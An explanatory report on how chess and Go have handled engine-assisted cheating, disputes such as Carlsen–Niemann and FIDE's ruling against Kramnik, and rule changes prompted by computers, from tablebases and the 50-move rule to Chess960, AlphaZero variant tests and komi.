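The most famous case began on 4 September 2022, when Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day without giving a reason, and many people took this as an accusation of cheating, although nobody found a phone. The organisers increased security and added a 15-minute delay to the broadcast. Two weeks later Carlsen resigned an online game against Niemann after one move. He then said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted.

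Niemann had admitted to cheating in online games on Chess.com when he was 12 and 16, but he denied ever cheating over the board. In October Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money, most recently in August 2020. Chess.com wrote that some of his over-the-board results deserved further investigation, but it found no proof that he had cheated in any of those games. Chess.com was buying Carlsen's company at the time, so it was not a neutral party. Regan also examined Niemann's recent over-the-board games and found no evidence of cheating.

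Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Nakamura and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and in August the parties announced a settlement. Chess.com let Niemann back on the site but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged there was no "determinative evidence" of cheating in the St. Louis game and said he was willing to play Niemann again. In December 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

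Niemann has admitted to cheating online, though how much he cheated is disputed. The allegation that he cheated against Carlsen remains unproven. The settlement did not establish that he was innocent, but he shouldn't have to prove his innocence after winning a game.

### The ruling against Kramnik

Kramnik, who had himself faced unproven suspicions of cheating in 2006, became the best-known accuser in chess. From 2023 he posted statistics about other players' online results, often with sarcastic comments or an invitation to draw conclusions. He called Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday tournament "Cheating Tuesday" and repeatedly cast suspicion on the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29, and FIDE's leadership filed a complaint against Kramnik the following month.

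The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the ruling of 3 July, records that the Czech grandmaster David Navara, one of the targets, described panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 68-point fall in his rating. Friends of Naroditsky said the accusations had left him obsessed with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that the accusations had caused his death, and Kramnik denies that they did.

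All three panel members found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty on six other charges, including psychological abuse and reckless accusations of cheating, and a majority cleared him on three. The panel banned him from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, but suspended the second year on condition that he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. It also ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

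The panel did not decide whether Kramnik's statistics were sound. Because he had not fully disclosed his method and had refused to answer the investigators' questions, the panel concluded that their report could not prove the method unreliable. The majority objected to his publishing names based on a method nobody had validated, when he could have used FIDE's confidential procedure.

Still, the experts' criticisms look strong. One of the experts, the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's own parameters to 50 leading Chess.com blitz players and found only normal variation. Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him and that he looked for "overperforming streaks", not just winning streaks.

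Long winning streaks can look more suspicious than they are. In 2023 Kramnik questioned Nakamura's run of 45.5 points from 46 online games. If a player has a 95% chance of winning each game, the chance of winning any particular 45 in a row is 0.95^45, or about 10%. Nakamura has played tens of thousands of games online, many of them in long series against much weaker opponents, so it would be strange if he had never had a run like that.

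The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with his colleagues about the reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, just as FIDE had not treated a player's withdrawal from a tournament as an accusation in an earlier case. He also thought other top players' complaints about online cheating gave Kramnik reasonable grounds for suspicion. The majority's view is more convincing. Widespread cheating on a site is a reason to check its players, but it isn't evidence against any one of them, and "Cheating Tuesday" wasn't a neutral title for a list of names.

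Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations, according to Алешин's *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). He then took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026. He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

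### How strict should the checks be?

The argument for stricter checks is that a strong player needs very little help to cheat effectively. A phone can now run an engine that beats any human, and a grandmaster who looks at it once a game may never produce a suspicious z-score. Statistics mostly can't stop this kind of cheating, but searches and broadcast delays can. Searches also protect honest players, because it is harder to accuse someone of hiding a device if officials scanned them on the way in.

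Statistical presumptions are harder to justify, because an innocent player may have no way to show their innocence beyond pointing to an outdated rating or some lucky preparation. Suspicion can do serious damage even without a charge, as it did to Navara. FIDE tries to limit this damage by keeping investigations confidential and treating a complaint as unfounded if it rests only on an unsupported belief that someone is playing too well for their rating.

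But confidentiality can also make players think that nobody is doing anything about cheating. Kramnik said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored him, and the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission accepted that his offer to cooperate with FIDE had led to nothing. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, had said publicly that he did not respect Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating. FIDE could publish how many players it tests, how many it flags and how many of those cases it later drops, without naming any of them, so that players could judge whether the system works.

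Physical checks should be stricter at many smaller events. A scan takes 30 seconds of an honest player's time, whereas being wrongly presumed a cheat could end their career. Lowering the statistical thresholds would catch more cheats but also more innocent players, particularly over the board, where cheating appears to be rarer. A high score below the threshold is a better reason to search a player than to ban them.

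## How do Go associations keep programs out of human games?

Go associations ban phones from the playing area, control where players go during breaks, and make many online players keep a camera on. Most of these rules were adopted after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. As in chess, the clearest cases have involved a confession or a hidden phone, and officials who tried to convict a player on statistics alone had to back down.

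### Before AlphaGo

Go had rules about phones and outside help long before programs could challenge professionals. In 2003 the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional association, began penalising players whose phones rang. A player lost two points for the first ring and forfeited the game for the second. The association was worried about noise and also objected to players clicking their fans or rattling walnuts, according to 褚 (2017), in *中国围棋禁带手机防AI作弊 午休时间不准回房间*. Chinese players had to keep their phones off so that a stronger player couldn't send them advice. At the 2015 MLily Cup, organisers disqualified the professional Tao Hanwen for texting during a game, although he said he had just remembered something he needed to deal with.

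The European Go Federation's *General Tournament Rules*, in force since July 2007, forbid players to use "any material or machines for study purposes" during a game. Under the same rules, referees should be very cautious before judging that someone has cheated. Outside help was already against the rules before strong programs appeared, but they made it far more valuable and let players get it without a skilled friend.

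### Devices and meal breaks

| From | Where | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Japan | No use of phones or tablets during games | AI, according to press reports |
| January 2017 | Korea | Similar ban | AI, according to press reports |
| Autumn 2017 | China | No devices, shorter lunch, no return to hotel rooms | AI, according to the association itself |
| October 2018 | Japan | Devices must go in lockers | None reported |
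| January 2021 | Japan | No leaving the playing area for meals | AI, according to a forum report |
| September 2021 | Japan | Unannounced searches of belongings | Fairness of official tournaments |
| April 2022 | Japan | Fewer and shorter meal breaks | None reported |
| 2023/24 season | Europe | Video link in two online team events | AI programs, and more social contact |

The Chinese Weiqi (Go) Association was the most direct about its motive. 褚 reports that officials attributed the new rules to how fast Go programs were improving. A player caught carrying or looking at a device during a game, including breaks, loses immediately. The association cut the lunch break from an hour to half an hour, and a player who needs to return to their room must take a referee. If a team's coach or leader uses AI to influence a game, the whole team loses its results for that round.

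These bans inconvenience amateurs, many of whom record their games on a phone or tablet. The American Go E-Journal's *Chinese go authorities ban phones at matches* (2017) reported that the Chinese announcement prompted the American Go Association's board to discuss what to do at its own tournaments. The organisers of the European youth championship, EYGC 2026, make players leave phones, headphones and smartwatches outside the hall and give them sheets for recording their moves.

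Japan's Nihon Ki-in tightened its rules in steps. Its 2017 ban carried a maximum penalty of expulsion from the association, but players still kept their own devices. The association introduced lockers in 2018. When it stopped players from leaving at mealtimes in 2021, it set aside part of the playing area for resting and counted the toilets as part of the playing area, according to Power (2021) in *The Power Report*. That September it approved searches in which a board member leads a group of officials who stop play, for example on one floor, and go through everyone's belongings. Anyone who has a device that can communicate, or who refuses the search, forfeits the game.

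These measures seem to have been preventive. Fairbairn (2020), in *New Nihon Ki-in rules*, reported that the 2021 restrictions were meant to stop cheating with AI, but knew of no incidents or rumours of it in Japanese professional Go. Under the 2022 change, games with less than three hours a side no longer stop for meals, and longer ones have a shorter lunch and no dinner break. The reason for this change is less clear. Fairbairn (2022), in *New time allowance rules in Japan*, thought fear of AI was the obvious explanation but had doubts about it, since players often eat together.

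Breaks matter in Go, as adjournments did in chess, because a player who spends an hour alone with a phone over lunch can use a program to find out what to play next.

### Players caught cheating

The most elaborate scheme on record took place in January 2020 at a Korean tournament for people trying to turn professional. One player filmed the board with a small hidden camera, and an accomplice in a nearby internet café entered the moves into a Go program. A Seoul court gave the player a one-year prison sentence with two years' probation and 120 hours of community service, according to Lee, in *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*. (Baduk is the Korean name for Go.)

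Kim Eun-ji was 13 and Korea's youngest professional when she used an AI program in an online game on 29 September 2020. *Go player cheated using AI* (Park, 2020) reported that she admitted it after her opponent complained. That November, the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year under its existing rule against outside advice in official competitions. Many people thought this was too lenient. The physicist Jaeup Kim, writing in the forum thread *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, thought her age had counted in her favour and took the announcement to mean that the standard ban would be three years in future.

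China also imposed a one-year ban in at least one competition. On 15 March 2022, the professional Liu Ruizhi used a program in the first round of the national championship preliminaries, which had moved online because of the pandemic. The association suspended him the same day and also blamed his supervisors, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Go player gets one-year ban for using AI during national competition* (2022).

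The association was much harsher on Qin Siyue, a teenage professional. On 15 December 2024, in the ninth round of the women's event at the national championship, referees making a routine check found that she was using an AI program on a phone. Shine's *Chinese Go player banned for 8 years after AI-assisted cheating* reports that she had entered the venue early that morning to hide the phone and tried to cover this up when officials questioned her. The investigators also had video and witnesses. Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) adds that the phone was under the table.

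On 26 February 2025 the association announced that it had banned Qin for eight years, revoked her professional rank and cancelled her results. A ban that long could end the teenager's career. Her case was worse than Kim's because she planned the cheating in advance and lied about it, but that hardly explains the whole difference between a one-year ban and an eight-year ban.

### The Metta case

Carlo Metta played for Italy in the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league. After his fourth-round game against Reem Ben David, the Israeli team protested, and the league's referee decided that Metta had used a Go program called Leela. Pandanet's *Decision* counted all his games that season as losses and banned him from that season and the next.

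The appeals commission reversed this on 18 May 2018. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the commission accepted that Metta's results had been exceptional and that the league manager had acted in good faith. But it found the analysis weak and thought it was "hard if not impossible" to prove with the available tools that someone had used outside help online. It recommended filming players instead.

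The case depended on how often Metta's moves matched Leela's, and players argued about this for months on a Go forum. In the thread *Decision*, one of them checked 50 of Metta's moves from an earlier win against Andrey Kulkov. Metta had played Leela's first choice 31 times (62%), while Kulkov had played it 34 times (68%) and lost. If any of Leela's top three choices counted as a match, Metta's rate was higher, at 86% to Kulkov's 80%, so which player looks more like a computer depends on the test.

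In *Decision*, another forum member, jlt, calculated how often honest players would get a suspicious score by luck. If a player has an 89% chance of matching the program on each move, the chance of matching on exactly 49 of 50 moves is 50 × 0.89^49 × 0.11, or about 2%. Players had already played 60 games in the league, so jlt expected at least one honest player to get such a score.

That argument depends heavily on the 89%, the highest figure available to jlt. With an 80% chance per move, the same score would come up about once in 5,600 tries, so it would be surprising to see it even once in 60 games. FIDE's z-scores in chess include an estimate of that chance. Go had no such estimate, so neither the accusers nor the defenders could say what a high score meant.

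### Why matching the engine proves so little

Professionals often choose the same moves as engines without cheating. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021 with the choices of the program KataGo. About 40% of the moves matched, although most of the games predate strong programs.

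Professionals now also memorise engine openings. Suppose a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves in a game and would match the engine on half of them unaided. If the player has memorised their first ten moves from an engine and still matches half of the other 20, the total is 20 out of 30, or 67%. A player could therefore exceed Metta's 62% against Kulkov without cheating.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of cheating than shared good moves, because strong players often find good moves by themselves but are less likely to make the same error as a particular program. A contributor to *Decision* (2018) considered one of Metta's mistakes important evidence against him because it had also been Leela's first choice. But one such move doesn't prove much, since a bad move that a program favors may also look natural to a person.

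### Cameras in Europe

The European Go Federation eventually took the appeals commission's advice. From the 2023/24 season it required a video link in the top division of the team league and in the European youth team championship. The European Go Federation's *Fair-Play Guide for online Go tournaments* (2025) tells players to:

- record a video call that shows both players' faces, with the sound on
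- close all other applications, including Go programs and opening dictionaries
- stay at the desk when it is their move, and in view of the camera unless they have a good reason to leave
- take off any headphones.

If someone reports a suspicious game, a committee compares the standard of play with the player's official strength and votes on whether the player cheated. The guide doesn't specify how large the difference must be. The federation says the cameras are meant to make online games feel more sociable as well as to address cheating. Pandanet now requires all players in the team league to use video.

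A camera pointed at a player's face doesn't show their screen, or a second screen behind it. The recording would make it harder to get help from another person in the room, but a careful cheat could still use a program without being caught.

### Li Xuanhao

In December 2022 the Chinese professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo, the Korean world number one, in the semi-final of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament. Li's national teammate Yang Dingxin then hinted on social media that Li had used AI. He challenged Li to 20 games in a room with all signals blocked and no toilet breaks, and offered to retire if the public thought he had wronged Li. Yang gave no clear evidence, according to Ryu's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?*.

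The Chinese association investigated and found no evidence of cheating. It banned Yang from competition for six months but let him play the final of the LG Cup, another international title, Global Times reported. As with Kramnik in chess, it was the accuser who was banned. The association was right to clear Li, since beating a stronger player isn't evidence of cheating. But letting Yang play the final probably spared him the most painful part of his punishment.

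Siding with the accuser can backfire on officials, as it did in shogi. In 2016 the Japanese shogi association suspended Miura Hiroyuki, a leading player. People suspected him of using a program, partly because he left his seat more often than usual, but the accusation was never proven. Fairbairn recalled in the thread about the 2021 Go rules that the association's president and several board members resigned and that Miura received compensation.

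### What engines have done to professional Go

None of these rules stops a player from studying with an engine before a game. Broadcasters can also use engines and commonly show viewers a bar with each side's estimated chance of winning, which the players must not see.

Studying with engines seems to have made professionals better. Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from a commercial database of professional games. For each one they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position, then compared the two:

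decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 97. After adjusting for which players were active in each year, the researchers found little change in scores between 1950 and 2016, then a sharp improvement.

They also measured how soon each game departed from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before in the same order but the tenth made the sequence new, the game scored 60 − 10, or 50. These scores tend to fall over time because every new game adds to the existing sequences, but they rose sharply after 2016.

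The two changes were connected. Before strong programs arrived, the move that first made a game different from earlier ones was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10. These are gains per move, and they add up over the 30 moves by each player that the study covers.

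Players could have produced these results simply by memorising KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that in several ways. Quality still rose when they:

- left out every move that matched KataGo's choice
- looked only at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a new sequence
- looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices.

They also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record, so that moves first found by an engine would no longer count as new, but this hardly changed the rise in novelty.

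Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement. A comparison of before and after doesn't prove that AI caused it, but a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years is hard to explain otherwise. One weakness is that KataGo also did the scoring, so a player who learned to choose the kinds of moves it rates highly would score better even where those choices make little difference to who wins.

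The rise in novelty is compatible with more recent reports that copying AI has made professional openings more alike. The novelty measure tracks the exact order of moves across the whole board, so two games can use the same fashionable corner patterns in a different order and still count as different. The data also end in 2021, and openings may have converged since then.

Professionals have had mixed feelings about AI. Lee Sedol said after his 2016 match that AlphaGo had made him doubt the moves he knew and realise that he had to study more. The Japanese professional Shibano Toramaru wrote a book about how AI had changed the opening, and called the change a revolution. Fairbairn, who helped compile the database that Shin and colleagues used, was less impressed. He recalled that the shogi association's toilets had once stocked a brand of paper called Chess, and suggested that the Go and shogi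 worlds look for one called AI.

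## Were the rules of chess and Go themselves changed?

The basic rules of chess and Go are almost the same today as before programs overtook the best players. FIDE changed one rule of chess because of computers, but reversed the change in 1992, five years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Since then, people who dislike what engines have done to chess have mostly promoted variants, which exist alongside the ordinary game. Go associations last made big changes to komi in the early 2000s.

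### The 50-move rule

The 50-move rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. It stops people from dragging out games that nobody can win. The Spanish priest Ruy López suggested this limit in 1561. But some winnable positions take longer than that.

Analysts found endings that take more than 50 moves to win long before computers did. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill claimed that a rook and bishop sometimes need more than 50 moves to beat a rook, and Aleksei Troitzky later showed the same for two knights against a pawn. FIDE's first exceptions for these endings were based on human analysis, but accounts differ on when they began. *The Saving 75-move rule* (Hashemi, 2023) dates them to 1928. *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* (Haworth) dates them to the 1970s, with a 100-move limit for two knights against a pawn from 1978 and for rook and bishop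 against rook from 1984.

Then Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, began solving endings completely with his chess machine Belle. Since 1851 many players had believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from a particular defensive position. In 1983 the endgame magazine EG reported Thompson's finding that the bishops win, but may need 66 moves. Theorists had also considered queen against two bishops a draw since 1634. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, notes that this view remained largely unchanged until Thompson found a 71-move win.

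### Working backwards from checkmate

Thompson's results came from tablebases. An engine normally searches forwards from the current position, but a program that builds a tablebase starts at the end of the game:

1. List every possible arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which the side to move is already checkmated as lost.
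3. Take back one move from each lost position. The player who made that move could force a win, so mark the earlier position as won for that player.
4. Look for positions in which every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. Mark these as lost.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new positions turn up. Everything left unmarked is a draw.

The number of rounds before the program marks a position shows how far that position is from checkmate. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

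The mathematician Richard Bellman described the approach in 1965, but each extra piece multiplies the number of arrangements in the tables by about 64. In endings without pawns, Stiller saved space by treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same position, but he still had to store 7.7 billion positions for a six-piece ending.

A tablebase can count the moves to checkmate or the moves to the next capture or pawn move, and the choice matters under the 50-move rule. In one of Haworth's examples, a player has two knights against a pawn and always takes the fastest route to checkmate. This player forces the pawn to move six moves too late, so the opponent can claim a draw.

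### Seventy-five moves, then fifty again

In 1989 FIDE replaced its 100-move exceptions with a limit of 75 moves in six endings. For each ending, the table shows the longest stretch without a capture or pawn move that the stronger side may need. Most of the figures come from Haworth's paper, but the 82 comes from a later forum post by GuyHaworth (2003), *Endgames' EGTs causing rule changes* ("EGTs" are tablebases).

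| Ending | Longest stretch, in moves |
|---|---|
| Rook and bishop against rook | 59 |
| Queen against two knights | 63 |
| Two bishops against knight | 66 |
| Queen and pawn on the seventh rank against queen | 69 |
| Queen against two bishops | 71 |
| Two knights against pawn | 82 |

Thompson's work probably wasn't the only reason for the change. According to ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)*, FIDE cut the limit immediately after a game between Ivan Nikolić and Goran Arsović in Belgrade. That game, played in February 1989, was drawn after 269 moves and more than 20 hours, as ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (5)* recounts. Much of it was rook and bishop against rook, played under the 100-move limit. Such a long game is a good reason to shorten the limit, but it doesn't explain why FIDE added queen against two bishops to the list, which Thompson's results do.

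The new list of exceptions was already too short, because it left out bishop and knight against knight, which can take 77 moves. In 1991 Stiller found that a rook and bishop can need 223 moves to make progress against two knights. According to Haworth, FIDE then "gave up the chase" and restored the 50-move limit for all endings in 1992. Hashemi is less sure of the year but confirms that the exceptions had gone by 2001. By 2013 the record number of moves needed had reached 545.

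FIDE was right to give up. These endings rarely occur, people can't follow the winning method, and the defender would have to sit through hundreds of moves. Haworth argues that the limit should not apply when a player can demonstrably win, as a computer with a tablebase can. That rule is reasonable for computers, but few human players could meet the condition.

Correspondence chess did change its rules because of tablebases. Haworth (2014) reports in *Chess Endgame News* that since January 2014 its federation has let players claim the tablebase result once only six pieces remain, even if the win would take more than 50 moves. It later extended this to seven pieces. In July 2014, FIDE made a game an automatic draw after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move. Hashemi explains that this was meant to keep tournaments on schedule when neither player claimed a draw, so the change had nothing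 to do with computers.

Thompson's tables solved a few small endings perfectly when the best programs were still far weaker than the world champion. The 1989 change was therefore a response to computers, but not to superhuman play.

### Chess960

Bobby Fischer, the American former world champion, presented his own version of chess in June 1996. It keeps the pieces and their moves but shuffles the back row before each game. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king must start between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's. Players can still castle, and the king and rook end up on the same squares as in ordinary chess.

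Each bishop can go on any of the four first-rank squares of its colour. The queen then has six squares to choose from, and the two knights can be placed on the remaining five in ten ways. The king and rooks fill the last three squares, with the king between the rooks. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, hence the name Chess960.

Fischer wanted to put creativity ahead of preparation, according to Hindustan Times' *Shuffle the back rank, keep the score* (2026). In ordinary chess, professionals memorise openings worked out in advance, sometimes for 20 moves or more. Shuffling the back-rank pieces makes this impractical. Spending even half an hour on each of the 960 starting positions, which isn't nearly enough, would take 480 hours.

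Engine preparation can't have been the whole motive for Chess960. When Fischer presented it, Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue, and players had been complaining about memorised openings for generations. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, proposed a larger board with extra pieces because he feared top players would soon draw every game.

Engines later made the complaint much stronger, since anyone can now have a superhuman program check an opening overnight. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) attribute the interest in variants partly to growing reliance on engine preparation. They also mention the many draws, and the games that end before either player has to think of a new move.

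Carlsen, who has often complained about how much preparation classical chess demands, helped turn Chess960 into a professional circuit under the name Freestyle Chess. He and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner held a first tournament in 2024 and launched a tour in 2025. Vincent Keymer, Carlsen and Levon Aronian won its first three main events, in Germany, Paris and Las Vegas. The organisers planned to call the tour's winner a world champion, but dropped the title for that season after FIDE objected.

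There are several objections to Chess960:

- Some starting positions give White a bigger advantage than others. Organisers can deal with this by having the players play each position twice, once with each colour.
- Players can go badly wrong in the first few moves, because the pieces start on awkward squares and familiar plans don't work.
- Spectators and amateurs lose the openings they know, which help them to follow a professional game and compare it with earlier ones.
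- Preparation is a skill too, and some players enjoy it. A good new idea in an old opening can be as creative as anything found at the board.

The last two are the most serious because no change to the format can fix them. They are reasons to keep ordinary chess, but they don't rule out playing Chess960 as well. Shuffling also doesn't prevent cheating, since an engine can play from any of the 960 positions.

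FIDE now treats Chess960 as a second form of chess. It includes the rules as a guideline in its Laws and organised world championships in 2019 and 2022. In 2026 its General Assembly in Samarkand approved plans for a separate Chess960 rating system, according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026). A separate list makes sense because a player whose standard rating depends on excellent preparation may do worse without that preparation.

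### Testing new rules with AlphaZero

Kramnik preferred to keep the normal starting position and change a rule. Many people would usually have to play a new version of chess for years before anyone could know whether the change improved the game. AlphaZero needs no human games to learn from, so DeepMind could train it on a new version and see what good play looked like. Kramnik and DeepMind's researchers tested nine small rule changes this way in a joint study.

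The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on each variant. Under each set of rules, it played 10,000 games against itself at about one second a move and 1,000 at about one minute a move. To keep it from repeating nearly the same game, the researchers had it choose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring moves its search rated higher.

| Version | Change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
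|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | Players may never castle | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate = win | A player who stalemates the opponent wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
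| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |

At both speeds, Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate = win had the fewest draws, and Pawn one square and Pawn-back had the most. The four variants with the fewest draws also gave White the largest advantage. With more thinking time, AlphaZero drew more often in every version, which suggests that all of them are draws with perfect play.

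Haworth reported in 2014 that Carlsen and the English grandmaster Nigel Short had already suggested that a stalemated player should lose. This change would make almost every existing tablebase wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues estimated how many openings would be worth playing as well. They took the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gives to each move and calculated the entropy of the first 20 turns, ten for each side:

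H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a whole sequence of moves. The number e^H is then the effective number of openings. If there were only three sequences, all equally likely, it would be exactly 3. Ordinary chess came out at about 2.6 trillion and no-castling chess at 1.0 trillion, so banning castling does not give players more openings overall.

However, banning castling allows more variety after the most popular first move, in which White moves the king's pawn two squares. In standard chess, AlphaZero usually replies with the Berlin Defence, a very solid system that Kramnik used to take the world title from Kasparov in 2000. White's main response is to castle. Without castling, the effective number of continuations after that first move rises from 20 billion to 810 billion.

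These results all come from AlphaZero playing itself. The researchers assume that positions hard for AlphaZero are also hard for people, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They also did not check whether AlphaZero was equally strong in every variant.

The early results with human players were encouraging. In December 2019, Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first no-castling match between grandmasters, in London. A no-castling tournament in Chennai the next month had a winner in 89% of its games, but without a comparable tournament under ordinary rules, it is hard to know how much of that was due to the ban. Viswanathan Anand beat Kramnik in a four-game no-castling match in Dortmund in 2021, but three of the games were draws.

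No-castling chess has remained a novelty, and FIDE has not adopted it. Unlike Chess960, it starts every game from the same position, so if professionals took it up, they would soon be memorising engine openings again.

### Komi in Go

Go can deal with an unfair starting position by changing a number. If Black wins too often, an association can raise komi.

Go associations changed komi several times before strong programs existed. Traditional professional games had no komi. White received 4.5 points in the early rounds of the first Honinbo tournament, which began in 1939, and 5.5 later became usual. Records of professional games showed that Black still won slightly more than half the time, so Japan and Korea moved to 6.5 around 2000, and China moved to 7.5 in 2002. Go programs were then weaker than good amateurs.

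Engines can now estimate fair komi. KataGo takes komi and the counting rules as inputs, so a user can give it an empty board and adjust komi until it rates both sides' chances of winning as equal. Users can check the result against games KataGo plays against itself. The usual estimates are 7 points under Chinese rules and 6 under Japanese rules.

The two values differ because Chinese and Japanese rules count points differently. Under Chinese rules, players score for their stones on the board and the empty points they surround, while under Japanese rules they score for surrounded points and captured stones. A game usually ends with a few neutral points between the two sides, each worth a point to whoever fills it under Chinese rules and nothing under Japanese rules. Black moves first and so often fills the last one, gaining an extra point under Chinese rules.

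Chinese counting also makes some changes to komi almost pointless. The board has 361 points, an odd number, so if the players divide all of them, the margin must also be odd. Black then needs to lead by seven to win with a komi of 5.5 or 6.5, and by nine with 7.5. This is why China went straight from 5.5 to 7.5.

If the engine estimates are right, the current komi of 7.5 in China and 6.5 in Japan and Korea both favour White by half a point, and lowering either by a point would favour Black by the same amount. Only a whole number would be exactly fair, but it would allow ties, which associations use the half point to prevent. New Zealand's rules use a komi of 7.

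The main Asian associations have kept their standard komi since AlphaGo's victories. They have little reason to change it, because half a point matters far less between people, who lose many more points through ordinary mistakes.

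## What rules apply where engines are allowed to play?

Where engines are allowed, the organisers' main problem is draws. In the most recently completed world correspondence chess final, where players could use any engine, every game was drawn except those decided by a player's death. Engine tournaments get more wins by starting games from positions that already favour one side.

### People playing with engines

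In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He drew the first match 3–3 against Topalov in León, Spain. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov later said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

An online tournament in 2005 let teams use any mix of people and computers. The organisers called this freestyle chess, a name also used for Carlsen's later, unrelated Chess960 tour. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and grandmasters joined for the main event. Two machines running Hydra, which decisively beat Michael Adams later that month, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle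 tournament* (2005).

The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and about 1400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Kasparov made the result famous as proof that a good way of working with computers could matter more than chess strength. One tournament is weak evidence for that claim, but it was plausible in 2005 because engines often disagreed, and it helped to know which one to trust in each kind of position.

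Two years later, a 32-processor machine playing without human help came first among 112 entrants in another freestyle qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It then finished sixth of ten in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). People apparently still added something to the engines' play, although Vasik Rajlich had also written Rybka, the best engine of the time.

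Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, thinks people are still better than engines at long-term planning when the pawns are locked. In *GM Jon Edwards, 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2023), he calls engines "miserable planners" and gives a game against Sergey Osipov in the final as an example.

That game shows that a person can have a plan the engines don't suggest, but not that the plan wins. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains that he wanted to make Black push a pawn deep into White's side of the board, so that White could double the rooks on the other wing and overwhelm Black's position. Getting halfway took 37 moves. Edwards thought he could force the pawn further, but not within 50 moves, so Osipov could have claimed a draw under the 50-move rule. Edwards tried something else,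 and the game was drawn anyway.

Players now do some of their work before the game. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards describes running two servers that can examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and says the best players need to know how to build and maintain such machines.

### Draws in correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026) requires every rated event to allow computers. In individual events, players may not take advice from another person about a game in progress. They also may not copy one opponent's moves against another, which would in effect make the two opponents play each other.

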